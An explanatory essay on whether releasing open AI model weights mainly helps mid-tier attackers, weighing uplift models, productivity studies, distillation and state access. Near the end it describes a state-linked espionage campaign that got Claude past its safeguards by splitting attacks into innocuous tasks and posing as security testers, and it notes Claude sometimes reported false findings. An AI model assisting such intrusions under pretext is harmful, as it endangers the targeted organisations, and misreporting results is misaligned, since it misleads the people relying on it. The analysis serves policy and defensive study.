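# Do open-weight AI models mainly help moderately resourced attackers?

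## What does the claim say, and about whom?

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model only through those servers, which is called closed access. Others release the model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the file, run the model on their own machines and change the weights. A 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA used much the same definition and named Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that had released models this way.

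In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies backed open weights in an open letter. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay from the following month, sets out the usual case on each side. Supporters argue that open weights are the only kind of AI a user can really own, while critics argue that nobody can stop criminals from using them.

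"Criminals" covers a lot of people, though, and a narrower claim concerns which attackers benefit. On this view, publishing a model's weights mainly helps moderately resourced attackers, such as ransomware gangs, hacking contractors, organised non-state groups and smaller state programmes. Three premises hold the claim up:

- Top-tier states gain little because they have substitutes. They can train a comparable model or steal one.
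- Novices gain little because a model is only one of the things an attack needs. They lack the complementary skills and resources: expertise, staff, laboratory materials, a way to turn stolen data into money.
- Attackers in between have enough of those things to put a model to work, but cannot build or steal one for themselves.

Plot the gain against the attacker's means and the curve would be an inverted U, low at both ends.

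Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true. If a model supplied the expertise that novices lack, novices would gain more. If a ransomware gang could get what it wants from a closed model, for example through a false account, it would have a substitute for open weights, which would then help moderately resourced attackers less. The claim is also only about who gains most from a release. A state might gain the least and still use that small gain to do more damage than a dozen gangs do with larger gains.

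### What a developer gives up

Under closed access, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can log it, refuse it, patch a safeguard after someone finds a way round it, close the account, or take the whole model offline. The developer loses these controls once the model is published. It can take down its download page, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no means of withdrawing it, and weak monitoring. Customisation may matter as much to an attacker as secrecy, because fine-tuning (training a model a little further on chosen examples) can make it stop refusing harmful requests.

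The difference between open and closed models is not absolute. Someone who runs an open model on a rented cloud service leaves traces with the host, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers could arrange some monitoring with such hosts. Users also persuade closed models to answer requests they are meant to refuse, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can remove the safeguards. A developer can also give the weights only to approved users. Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but the weights became available to almost anyone.

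Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use it much like an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, warns that stolen weights would carry similar risks, possibly without any of the mitigations. The premise about top-tier states relies partly on such theft, but the report records no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

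### Uplift compared with what?

The claim is about marginal uplift. Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model, and marginal uplift is the part that open weights add beyond what the same attacker could get from closed models, other open models, the internet or hired help.

The idea comes from a related one, marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as the additional risk that society runs because of open models. This risk depends on defenders as well as attackers. They propose six steps for assessing it. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences already exist against it. After that, the analyst presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions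 behind the assessment.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also tried the steps themselves on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had good tools for that, and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Both judgments are about the models of early 2024, and the one on software flaws in particular may now be out of date.

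The choice of baseline can decide the answer before anyone collects evidence. For example, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on biological questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, two Chinese open-weight models did about as well, and the top scorers were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

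How much gpt-oss helps an attacker who wants that sort of advice depends on the alternative. It looks like a large gain over a search engine, since it answers nearly as well as an expert. It adds almost nothing to the Chinese models, which the attacker could already download. It is very slightly worse than the closed model at answering the questions, so any advantage over that model must come from the lack of refusals and logs.

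Developers use different baselines. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, though Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Amazon counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If every developer uses other open models as the baseline, each release in a long series can look harmless while the total uplift keeps growing.

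Attackers have different baselines, and this matters most for the claim about moderately resourced attackers. A state with its own near-frontier model starts with that model, while a gang starts with whatever models it can rent, trick into helping, or download.

### Three groups and six attributes

The groups need definitions before anyone can test the claim:

- A novice has little or no training in the relevant field and little money or organisation.
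- A moderately resourced attacker has some skilled people, money and organisation but could not train a frontier model.
- A top-tier state can train, steal or otherwise obtain near-frontier models and can field expert attack teams.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, groups hackers in nearly the same way. The first class is highly capable states. The second is less capable states, organised crime groups and companies that sell hacking to governments. The third is less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

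A ladder like this treats skill and resources as if they rose together, and often they don't. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, splits an attacker into six attributes and grades each one separately. Technical sophistication is the ability to run, extend or modify AI models. Domain knowledge is expertise in the harmful field itself, such as microbiology or hacking. The others are organisation, infrastructure (the equipment and facilities an attacker already has), money and time. Zhang fills in the grid for two imaginary attackers:

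| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Domain knowledge | 3 of 5 (graduate microbiology) | 2 of 5 (knows little about its targets) |
| Organisation | 1 of 5 (works alone) | 2 of 5 (five people, informal leader) |
| Infrastructure | 2 of 4 (shared university laboratory) | 3 of 4 (bought tools, rented systems) |
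| Money | 1 of 5 (under $1,000) | 3 of 5 ($50,000 to $1 million) |
| Time | 4 of 5 (one to six months) | 2 of 5 (a day to a week) |

The researcher is skilled but has little money. The gang has money and is good with AI tools, but lacks knowledge about its target. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide a difference in how Zhang expects a model to help them. The researcher would want a collaborator for planning and logistics, while the gang would want help filling the gaps in its knowledge.

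The researcher is also hard to place in the threefold scheme. Graduate training rules out "novice", and someone with no colleagues and under $1,000 is hardly "moderately resourced". If open weights help such a person a great deal, it is unclear whether that is evidence for or against the claim.

Classifying attackers by money alone gives some odd results. Zhang based the financial tiers on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, which puts them only in the middle tier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, which puts it in the same financial tier as nation-states.

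### Who has argued it?

The claim has no standard wording. Analysts have sorted people who misuse language models into tiers since at least 2019, when OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) distinguished three tiers in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*: low-skilled people with few resources; people with moderate programming skills, who might build spambots and fake-news generators; and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state. They saw minimal immediate risk from the moderately skilled and thought the advanced groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motive for misuse.

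OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), again ranked attackers by skill and resources. The GPT-3 team had monitored forums where people discuss malware and fraud. Since a burst of discussion about GPT-2 in 2019, it had found fewer experiments and no successful deployments. The team also consulted professional threat analysts and reported no discernible change in how advanced groups operated. The models were still too weak to help attackers at any level.

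*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank), has the plainest recent wording of the claim in a section headed "Mid-Tier Actors Gain the Most". However, that section is about AI in hacking generally, rather than open-weight models in particular. Its evidence includes leaked chats in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta discuss using ChatGPT, a closed service, to draft phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware). The chats are evidence that a moderately resourced group gained from AI, but not that open weights helped. If anything, they are evidence against open weights making a difference, since the group already had a substitute.

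In biology, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, come closest to making the full claim. They write that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still constrained by their expertise and by the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure, which lets them turn information into operational capacity. States, and groups with equivalent resources, may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. This is a judgement about how uplift ought to vary, and Chan and colleagues ask for future evaluations to report results separately for each kind of user. Google makes a looser claim in passing, saying it expects "low to medium resourced actors" to get the most uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which groups novices with moderately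 resourced actors.

Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, proprietary data and automated laboratories. The inverted U can therefore depend on whether gains are measured in absolute or relative terms. If a weak team's chance of success rises from 10% to 20% and a strong team's from 80% to 90%, both gain ten percentage points, but the weak team's chance doubles while the strong team's grows by an eighth.

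Other writers expect the gain to go to different attackers, or to all of them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists benefits for less-skilled individuals, criminal syndicates and states. The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, worries in *Beyond the binary* that open releases could lower the barrier for well-resourced actors. In the formal model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), opportunistic attackers get nearly all the uplift from a release because they have almost no other way to get the capability.

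*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how AI changes the number of attacks at different levels of attacker. The largest estimated increases were in phishing and data breaches at the two lowest levels, while the number of attacks fell for top-level espionage using the best AI of the time. But the number of attacks rises when newcomers join in, even if each remains fairly incompetent, so it doesn't measure what a single attacker can achieve.

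The NCSC's 2024 assessment is the most direct comparison, because its classes match the three groups so closely. It forecast the uplift from AI over the following two years, on a scale running from minimal through moderate and plain "uplift" to significant:

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, contractors, organised crime | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
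| Phishing, deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The middle column is never the only one with the highest rating. That fits poorly with the claim, although the forecast covered both open and closed AI, and the period it covered has ended. The qualifier "from a low base" also matters, because someone who could barely write a convincing email can improve enormously and still be a poor hacker.

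NCSC's May 2025 update, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, bears more directly on open models. NCSC expected only highly capable states to harness AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, and thought most other groups would almost certainly use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. This fits the premise that moderately resourced attackers cannot build their own models, but "commercial" means they can use closed models as well as open ones. NCSC also expected skilled criminals to bypass the safeguards on available models and sell the resulting tools as a service, so novices could rent the skills that the claim assumes they lack.

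## Why would the gain be largest in the middle?

Publishing a model's weights helps an attacker who can use the model and could not soon have got something as good elsewhere. Commey expresses these two conditions as a formula. The paper aims to compare ways of releasing a model, and most of it compares attackers with defenders, but the formula applies to any group and shows when the gain follows an inverted U.

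An attacker's gain, measured at a time t after the release, is

gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model would be to that attacker, on whatever scale the analyst picks, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which the attacker would find an adequate substitute if the developer kept the weights private. The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ, or two years if λ is 0.5 per year. The term e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718, is the probability that the attacker would still have no substitute at time t.

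If the developer withholds the model, the attacker has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of getting the capability from a substitute by time t. Publication raises the probability of having the capability to 1, an increase of e^(−λt). Multiplying this increase by q gives the formula for the expected gain in capability. A year after publication, an attacker who would have had an equivalent within a month anyway is almost no better off, however useful the model is.

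An attacker may have several ways to find a substitute, and λ is the sum of their rates. Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors. If a gang would distil a closed model at a rate of 0.1 per year and buy access through an intermediary at a rate of 0.2 per year, its λ is 0.3.

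The arithmetic is this simple because it rests on strong assumptions. Commey treats each rate as constant, so an attacker who has been looking for three years is no more likely to succeed next month than one who started yesterday. This poorly describes a state training its own model, which presumably gets closer to finishing over time.

The analysis also treats access as all or nothing, but real substitutes are often partial. A gang with a false account on a closed service might get half of what it wants before the developer closes the account, and open weights could then add at most the other half. Whether a substitute is adequate also depends on the task. Commey notes that one model can replace another for finding software flaws but not for running a whole intrusion, so the same gang can have a high λ for one job and a low one for another.

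Commey also assumes that attackers find substitutes independently, which rules out events that give everyone a substitute at once. One such event occurred in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason step by step that anyone in the world could download that day. If rival releases come at the same rate for everybody, they lower the inverted U but keep its shape, because they add the same amount to every λ and shrink every gain by the same proportion. A rival release that was good enough for a gang but not for a state would change the shape, because it would reduce the gang's gain but not the state's.

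### Three invented attackers

Suppose q runs from 0 to 1 and the date of interest is one year after the release. All the inputs in this table are invented:

| Attacker | Usefulness (q) | Rate of finding a substitute (λ, per year) | Average wait | Chance of still having no substitute after a year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 years | 95% | 0.095 |
| Moderately resourced gang | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 years | 74% | 0.519 |
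| Top-tier state | 1.0 | 3 | 4 months | 5% | 0.050 |

The novice has almost no other way to get the model's capabilities but can do little with them. The state could use the model fully but would very probably have had an equivalent within the year without it. The gang gains five times as much as the novice and ten times as much as the state.

The peak is easy to move. If models got better at guiding beginners and the novice's q rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the novice's gain would be 0.571, more than the gang's, and gains would fall steadily as attackers' resources increased. The novice's gain overtakes the gang's at a q of about 0.55.

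The state could instead have expert hackers but no good substitutes, because its own AI industry is far behind and the leading laboratories guard their weights well. With a λ of 0.5 instead of 3, its gain would be 0.607, and the largest gain would move from the middle to the best-resourced attacker. The gang gains more than the state only if the state's average wait is less than about eighteen months.

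The premise that top-tier states have good substitutes is partly true by definition, because a state without them isn't top-tier. We still need evidence on how many states with expert attack teams also have good substitutes.

The answer also depends on how long ago the model was released. On the day of release, nobody has had time to find a substitute, so every gain equals q and the state gains most. With the numbers in the table, the gang overtakes the state after about seven weeks. It then stays ahead of the novice for nearly eight years, by which time all the gains are small. The right answer can therefore differ between the first month after a release and the next few years.

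Adding up the gain over the whole period avoids picking a date. If we discount later years at a rate ρ, each attacker's total gain is q/(λ + ρ), which follows from another of Commey's results. At Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35 per year, the gang again gains the most, with a total of 1.08, compared with 0.30 for the state and 0.25 for the novice.

### The condition for a peak in the middle

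For the gain to be largest in the middle, usefulness must rise by a larger factor than the chance of having no substitute falls as skill increases up to the middle, and by a smaller factor after it. In the table, usefulness grows sevenfold between the novice and the gang, while the chance of having no substitute falls only from 95% to 74%, a factor of 1.3. Between the gang and the state, usefulness grows by a factor of 1.4, while the chance of having no substitute falls from 74% to 5%, a factor of about 15.

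If a model were equally useful to everyone, only the speed of finding substitutes would matter, and the least capable attackers would gain most. The rising side of the inverted U therefore depends entirely on the model being more useful to more skilled attackers. For highly skilled attackers, that greater usefulness can outweigh their ability to find substitutes quickly. In one of Commey's cases, a group finds substitutes four times as fast as another but gets five times as much out of the model, and it still gains slightly more from a release after one year (0.68 against 0.61).

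Commey's model does not predict an inverted U. It gives opportunistic attackers a λ close to zero, so they receive nearly their full q, whatever its value. It also puts state agencies and organised criminal groups into a single class of sophisticated adversaries who can all seek substitutes, so it has no middle group. To support the claim about moderately resourced attackers, the model would have to split that class in two and give criminal groups a much lower λ than state agencies. Commey gives no evidence for or against such a split. The baseline λ of 0.95 for the whole class is an illustrative assumption, and Commey lists the time these attackers need to find a substitute among six quantities that remain unmeasured.

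One part of the model even weakens the case that the gain is largest in the middle. Commey lets sophisticated attackers choose how much effort to put into finding a substitute, and those who value the capability more try harder and find one sooner. A higher q therefore tends to bring a higher λ. A gang that could make good money from a model has a strong incentive to look for a stolen account or a middleman, and if it finds one quickly, open weights add little.

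Safeguards mainly affect the low-resource end of the curve. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove an open model's refusals and so get its full usefulness either way, but that safeguards will deter some opportunists. A developer that publishes a model should then keep the safeguards if the misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause legitimate users. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%, and the safeguarded release does much better than the unrestricted one. The unrestricted release does better when there is very little opportunistic misuse to deter.

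Removable safeguards could therefore help produce an inverted U. The more capable novice, with a q of 0.6, has a gain of 0.571. If safeguards stopped 62% of such novices, their average gain would fall to 0.217, and the peak would return to the middle. But the 62% is an assumption and may be too high, because one skilled person can strip the safeguards and post the altered file for others to download, or sell access to it. A novice may then only need to know where to look.

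### Does usefulness rise with skill?

The plainest reason to think a model is more useful to attackers with more resources is that they can afford the hardware to run it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. Commey writes that for anyone without that equipment, "downloadable" is still far from "usable". A well-funded gang might be able to run K3, but a teenager with a laptop could not. This only applies to the largest models, though. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

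It is harder to say whether expertise makes a model more useful. The best evidence on how gains vary with skill comes from studies of ordinary work, much of it with models that are now several years old. These studies didn't involve attacks, so their results apply to attackers only by analogy.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company while the company introduced an assistant, built on GPT-3, that read each chat and suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, and agents with two months in the job did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months did without it. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

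Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. Low-skilled agents who used it began to write more like high-skilled ones, and the agents who followed its suggestions most closely gained the most. If AI helped attackers in the same way, the novice's q would be high and the inverted U would disappear.

A field experiment in Kenya found nearly the opposite. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners. Some received a GPT-4 business adviser they could message on WhatsApp, and the rest received a written guide. The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But according to the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who had been doing badly did nearly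 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but Otis and colleagues found that they differed in which advice they acted on. The weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. The stronger owners chose changes that suited their own business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts.

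*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, offers an explanation for both results. AI narrows the gap between weak and strong users when it supplies expertise the weak users lack or when its output is reliably good, but widens the gap when users have to judge its advice themselves.

An experiment with management consultants produced both effects. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that on tasks within the AI's abilities, initially weaker consultants improved by about 43% and stronger ones by 17%. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

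By this reasoning, who gains most should depend on the attack. Writing a phishing email is like writing a customer-support reply, because the model can write a good one and the attacker only has to send it. Novices could therefore gain a lot. Working through a defended network, or finding out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, is more like running a business, because the attacker has to notice when the advice is wrong. For attacks like these, the gain is more likely to be largest in the middle. As models get more reliable, though, these attacks should become more like phishing, with less need for the attacker to catch mistakes.

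Programming is a closer analogy to hacking, and the evidence there mostly suggests that skilled people gain more from AI. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Experienced developers became more productive. *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), a summary from Corvinus University, one of the universities involved, puts their gain at 6.2% more contributions. Early-career developers showed no significant benefit, even though they used AI for about 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced developers. But these adoption figures are for the end of 2024, before coding agents became common.

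Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude, the company's AI model, used each transcript to rate how much the user seemed to know about the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5–7% of the time.

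The inverted U requires q to have that shape, rising steeply at the bottom and then changing little. If usefulness only doubled between the novice and the gang, instead of growing sevenfold, the gang would still gain more than the novice in the worked example, because its chance of having no substitute is only about a fifth lower. If usefulness then stayed flat between the gang and the state, the state would gain less than the gang because it has better substitutes.

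However, Anthropic measured how often people succeed with the tool, while q should measure how much the tool adds. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time with the tool might never have succeeded without it, so the full 15% would be gain. An expert who succeeds 33% of the time might have managed most of that by hand. Novices could well gain more even if experts succeed twice as often.

It is also unclear which skill counts. In Anthropic's data, it was knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of software engineers. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked people to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Competence at using AI predicted who gained from the model, but grades and prior knowledge did not. This competence meant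 getting good answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them. People who were poor at this gained little or did worse.

The two findings suggest that different attackers would benefit most. If knowledge of the task matters most, a graduate microbiologist gains more from a model than a gang that is good with computers but knows no biology, though the gang could gain more if competence with AI matters most.

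At the top of the range, usefulness may stop rising or even fall. The best customer-support agents did slightly worse work with the assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, also suggests that AI can disrupt how top performers work. If elite hacking teams are similar, states would gain little from a model even if they had no substitute for it.

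The effect of more autonomous AI is harder to guess. An agent that can do the whole job would not necessarily make a novice the equal of an expert. In the economic theory set out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), AI that can only assist people tends to benefit the least knowledgeable most, while AI that can work by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, unless it knows everything, in which case it leaves them worse off. The theory applies only loosely to attackers, because it is about firms whose workers compete with the AI for jobs, whereas a gang still gains when an agent replaces one of its members. Trials with real attack tasks, such as RAND's hacking trial, are a better guide than any of these analogies.

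### Gain per attacker and total harm

Total harm depends on the number of attackers as well as the gain to each. Suppose there are 10,000 novices, 500 moderately resourced groups and 5 top-tier states, each with the gain in the table above. The novices' gains add up to about 951, the moderately resourced groups' to 259 and the states' to 0.25. The novices account for nearly four fifths of the total, even though each gains less than a fifth as much as a moderately resourced group.

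These calculations assume a unit of capability is equally dangerous in anyone's hands, but Commey multiplies each group's gain by a weight for how much harm the group does with it. To match the novices, the middle groups would have to do about 3.7 times as much harm with each unit of gain as the novices do, and states about 3,800 times as much.

Weights like these could be reasonable, because most people who could misuse a model never try, while ransomware gangs carry out attacks for a living. If one novice in a hundred ever attacked anyone, and half of the gangs did, the totals would be about 10 for novices and 130 for gangs, putting the middle groups far ahead. But a single state attack on a country's power grid might outweigh both.

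A release can also increase the number of attackers. Commey models opportunists mainly in this way, as extra misuse that grows as access gets easier.

For each of nine kinds of attack, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It also reports "efficacy uplift", the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, which is its closest measure of the gain per attacker. Efficacy uplift was not strongly correlated with how capable the attackers were, which counts equally against the inverted U and the idea that novices gain most.

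This evidence is weak, however. Most of the estimates came from a language model playing five security specialists. Nine human experts estimated only one of the scenarios, in which a mid-level group attacks smaller firms with ransomware. They expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated estimates, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the simulated estimates were too low for mid-level groups in particular, they could have missed a peak in the middle.

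## Do the most capable states gain little?

The claim that the most capable states gain little depends on their being able to get a comparable model even if nobody published one. If a state already has such a model, as in one of Commey's cases, a release adds nothing. A state without one could train one, distil one from a stronger model, steal one, misuse a closed model, or download another country's. Some of these options are open to only a few states, and there is hardly any public evidence of theft.

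### Training a model at home

The United States has this option because American companies build the leading closed models. China has it too, but with much less computing power.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and assumed that Huawei had filled them with the chips it was selling at the time. This gave a capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity.

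Huawei's sales give a rough idea of China's supply of domestic AI chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, they equal about 690,000 H100s, well short of Colossus 2 alone. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI, which produced all these estimates, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

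There is some evidence on the other side. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, describes a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. That figure measures electrical power, though, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

A shortage of chips limits how many models China can train and how many customers it can serve. The shortage matters less to an intelligence service, which needs one good model and enough hardware for its own staff. Chinese developers keep producing models that trail the best American ones by only months, so China can meet that need. Few other countries have a developer near that level.

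### Distillation and theft

Distillation makes up for some of the missing chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation was attractive because a developer could pay for a hard answer once and keep using it.

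Chinese companies have since done this on a far larger scale, according to a September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this. They write that Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

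Some of the advisory's dates don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an obvious interest in its answer. If the official is right, China's supply of strong models depends on American companies failing to prevent distillation. The other account implies that Chinese developers could continue without it, but more slowly.

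American companies can make copying harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude, made through thousands of fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026. But Z.ai gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable because the safeguards degraded its results. It turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Distillation therefore works best on widely sold models, and a state cannot use it to copy a model that nobody outside the company can query.

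A successful copy gives a state much of what open weights would, because it runs on the state's own machines without the original's safeguards. But others can often get the copy too. A gang with enough hardware can also download Kimi K3. When companies distill a model and publish the result, both gangs and the Chinese state get a substitute, which weakens the contrast between them.

The evidence for theft is much thinner. States do steal software. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2026 took a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. But the closest thing in the same report to an attempt to steal a frontier model came from a Russian-speaking criminal, who tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude and failed each time. The criminal was trying to use the model, not necessarily to take its weights. A state that had stolen weights would have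 good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that theft hasn't happened, but it does mean that the argument can't rely much on theft.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

States can also use closed models under false pretences. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks, and judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state.

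The human operators chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They had built a framework around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to split each attack into small technical jobs and give them to separate instances of Claude. A job such as scanning a server or testing a password looks harmless on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

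Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators decided whether to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords inside a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

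The investigation confirmed a few successful break-ins. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

Chinese hackers could already download capable Chinese models at the time, including R1. The group probably chose Claude because it was better at this kind of work, and they cared more about that than about secrecy. If so, the case supports the premise, because the group had a closed model it preferred, and another open model no better than the existing ones would have added little.

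But using a closed model allowed Anthropic to intervene. Over ten days, it banned the accounts as it found them, warned victims and shared what it had learned with the authorities. A group running an equally good open-weight model on its own servers would have faced none of this, so its gain would be the ability to continue the operation.

It is also hard to generalise from one group's choice, because Anthropic can only see people who use Claude. A Chinese team running R1 on its own hardware would not appear in Anthropic's reports. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

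### What a state gives away by using someone else's servers

Intelligence services have stronger reasons than most users to keep their questions private. A foreign company that saw a list of targets, or a piece of malware they want to improve, would learn a good deal about what they are doing.

Using a company from one's own country may not solve the problem. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, thought it was using Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. The footage came from an archive that included cameras outside military sites. An IT operator handling data from an agency linked to the Russian defence ministry thought they were using DeepSeek. Both were sending the material to an American company, and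 the IT operator's requests included working credentials for a government database.

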